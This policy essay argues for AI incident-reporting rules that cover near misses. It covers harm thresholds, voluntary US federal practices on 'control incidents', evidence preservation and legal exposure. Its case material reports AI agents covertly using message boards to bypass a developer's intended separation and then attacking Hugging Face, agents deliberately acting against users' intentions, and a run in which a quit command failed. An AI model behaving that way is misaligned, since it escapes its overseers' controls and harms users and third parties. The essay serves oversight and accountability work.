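Lawmakers have good reasons to make reporting depend on harm. Deaths and large losses are fairly easy to recognise, they are rare enough for officials to read every report, and they justify interfering with a private company. But most warnings come from events that do little or no harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm, so a rule limited to major harm would have missed more than 99% of them.

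The missed events include early occurrences of faults that later cause serious harm. If a fault has a 1% chance of causing reportable harm each time it occurs, there is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that the law covers none of its first 20 occurrences. If the fault occurs about once a month and the company deletes transcripts after 30 days, investigators who arrive after the first serious harm will have little more than the latest transcript.

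An earlier duty to report might have changed how OpenAI handled the message boards. An internal team saw an agent using the first board around 26 May. If the law had covered near misses and set California's 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the board by about 10 June, more than two weeks before its on-call staff decided to let an evaluation continue. Those staff would not automatically have seen a report to the state, but somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and decide how serious it was, and the next team could have found that account. A duty that began only with the discovery on 27 June would have come too late, because the report would have been due on 12 July, while the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

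A harm threshold also works badly when the cause is unknown. The EU's definition covers only harm that an AI system led to, directly or indirectly. If a company's records disappear and its engineers cannot tell whether an agent or a faulty disk was responsible, they may reasonably decide there is no AI incident to report.

Reporting laws that included near misses would still leave out behaviour that is merely puzzling. No law described here would have required a report on "lazy" GPT-4 or the goblins. SB 53 also doesn't appear to cover the errors that let graders read models' reasoning at three companies. Those errors injured nobody and were mistakes by engineers rather than deception by a model, although they may have made future deception harder to detect. For most such cases, requiring companies to keep an internal record would make more sense than requiring them to tell the government.

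### The federal steps of October 2026

In October the US government adopted a definition that does not depend on harm. First, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to disclose any incident with their models at once and to repair the harm quickly. Days later, at its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report. A day later, three federal bodies (the standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency) published voluntary practices for incidents that happen while developers are training or evaluating advanced AI agents.

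Hoefer explains that the practices cover a "super intelligence control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls on it. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. A control near miss is an event that falls short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. OpenAI's message boards would almost certainly have qualified, because the agents were bypassing a separation the company had intended.

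The practices also come closest to what should happen after an unexplained incident. Under them, companies should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause, and strengthen controls before restarting the system. OpenAI had restarted its evaluations on 7 July without analysing the root cause.

Under the definition, an event is not a control incident if its primary cause was an instruction from an adversary, such as a prompt injection hidden on a web page. This exclusion is sensible for statistics, since attacks and unprompted misbehavior call for different responses. But it could be hard to apply, because a company has to know the cause first. When staff cannot tell whether somebody manipulated the agent, the safest course is to file a provisional report and correct the category later.

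The main weakness is that the practices are voluntary. The White House's demand for disclosure is not a statute. Several bills on advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026, but none had become law.

### Who should investigate, and with what evidence

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases and better ways to identify whose agent was responsible. Developers would have to plan fixes, and someone would have to check that they made them. The NTSB's numbered recommendations serve a similar purpose in aviation.

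METR has set out in more detail what investigators would need. In July, after the Hugging Face breach, it proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they should be able to:

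- run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts or use the original test environments;
- interview staff;
- search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour.

Investigators could learn more by retraining a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR wants them to ask whether specific training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fix would address the root cause. Asking the second question would have exposed the weakness of OpenAI's 5 July fix.

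METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings first. It would likely be an investigator itself, so it would gain influence from its own proposal. But it also had direct evidence that the problem was widespread. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

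Even an investigator with full access needs evidence that still exists. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists what developers should keep, and several earlier cases suggest why each item matters:

| Evidence to keep | Question it could help answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it | Did the fault lie in the model or elsewhere? | Claude's three bugs in 2025 |
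| A log of changes to training and software | What changed before the behaviour began? | "Lazy" GPT-4 |
| The exact model version, settings and random seed | Can anyone make it happen again? | Gemini's message to a student |
| The state of each tool before, during and after the run | What was the agent responding to? | The Claude run in which the command to quit failed |

The paper proposes putting redacted logs in the incident report and saving complete ones for investigators. It suggests keeping the complete logs for an initial period, and longer if somebody needs to investigate. As an example of current practice, it cites Anthropic, whose policy in 2025 was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its usage rules.

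A short default storage period works only when people notice a problem quickly, which Anthropic did not do with its January incident. The paper partly addresses this by recommending longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, which would include cybersecurity tests. Longer storage in those areas helps less with an anomaly in ordinary use that nobody recognises at the time. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing. The paper acknowledges that this may rule out a full investigation, and suggests limiting who can have such an agreement.

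GovAI wants the law to specify what developers must preserve. That would be better than relying on each company's judgement, because companies have to decide what to delete before they know which records will matter.

### Candour and legal exposure

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, medicine and dams. They identify seven choices in designing a system:

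- its purpose;
- who sends and receives reports;
- whether it covers safety, security or rights;
- how close to harm an event must come;
- whether reporting is voluntary;
- whether the reporter is anonymous;
- what happens after a report arrives.

The purpose of a reporting system affects most of the other choices about it. A system can help people learn from incidents or hold somebody responsible for them, but few do both well. People who expect a fine are less likely to volunteer an honest account, and Hoefer makes the same point about AI. A useful report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish the same facts. California's attorney general has announced an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

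Fear of liability can make reports vague, and Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies may also deliberately keep fewer records if they expect opponents to use them in court. A badly designed reporting law could therefore cause some of the forgetting it was meant to prevent. Legal protection seems to help, since 72% of physicians in one survey said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from disclosure in lawsuits. GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for candid, early reports.

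This is a stronger argument for protecting reports than for making them voluntary. NASA's confidential system for pilots has worked well, but when the Federal Railroad Administration copied it, only 23 of 800 railway companies took part. AI developers compete fiercely and keep technical details secret, so they may behave more like the railways. Mandatory reporting can also work. Wei and Heim cite a study in which requiring data breaches to be reported to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful.

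One workable compromise would be to punish companies that fail to report or that destroy evidence, while limiting how a prompt, honest report can be used against them. Victims could still sue using other evidence. The public would have reason to object to broader protection, because a reckless company should not escape responsibility by reporting its conduct first.

### Cost and trivial reports

A low threshold could produce more reports than officials can handle. By late September, AI companies and researchers were looking into tens of thousands of possible incidents. Wei and Heim warn that reporting systems can fill up with information of little use, particularly if people submit ordinary product complaints. Sidhu and colleagues say it is unclear whether repeated failures should count as one incident or many.

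Software can do some of the sorting, but it will not find every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that reported only what its monitors flagged would miss many problems that customers and staff had noticed.

Duplicate rules add to the burden of reporting. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. To limit duplication, SB 53 allows the state to let a company comply by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. Wei and Heim did not do a full cost-benefit analysis, and they acknowledge that other policies might achieve more.

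The objection about volume applies mainly to reports that officials have to read. A company could log every suspected incident and near miss, send the government a short report on those above a severity threshold, and investigate only a few at length. Phased reporting would reduce the burden further, because the company could say in its first notice that the cause was unknown. A later deadline should then require either an explanation or an account of what the company had tried, because otherwise the easiest course would be to leave the cause listed as unknown.

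### Lessons other companies never receive

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must each year publish anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

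Incident reports are hard to anonymize in such a small industry. NASA can protect a pilot's identity by removing the name from a report because thousands of other pilots fly similar aircraft. Only a handful of companies train the most powerful models, so a description of an unusual training method might identify one of them. Officials may respond by publishing little more than totals. Congress could learn from a count of four deception incidents that a problem existed, but the count would not help engineers prevent another.

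Companies can also share information directly with each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among AI companies that covers vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and worrying new capabilities. The agreement is limited to national security and public safety, and it is unclear how companies use it. Odd behaviour that a model learned in training might not fit any of these categories.

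Wei and Heim point out that sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning, but sharing information about security weaknesses carries risks. OpenAI was therefore right to tell JFrog privately about the flaw in its software before the public heard of it. The same caution hardly applies to a grader that reads a model's reasoning by mistake, because no attacker is waiting to exploit that error. Anthropic could have warned other developers about the error as soon as it found it, before working out how much it had changed its models.
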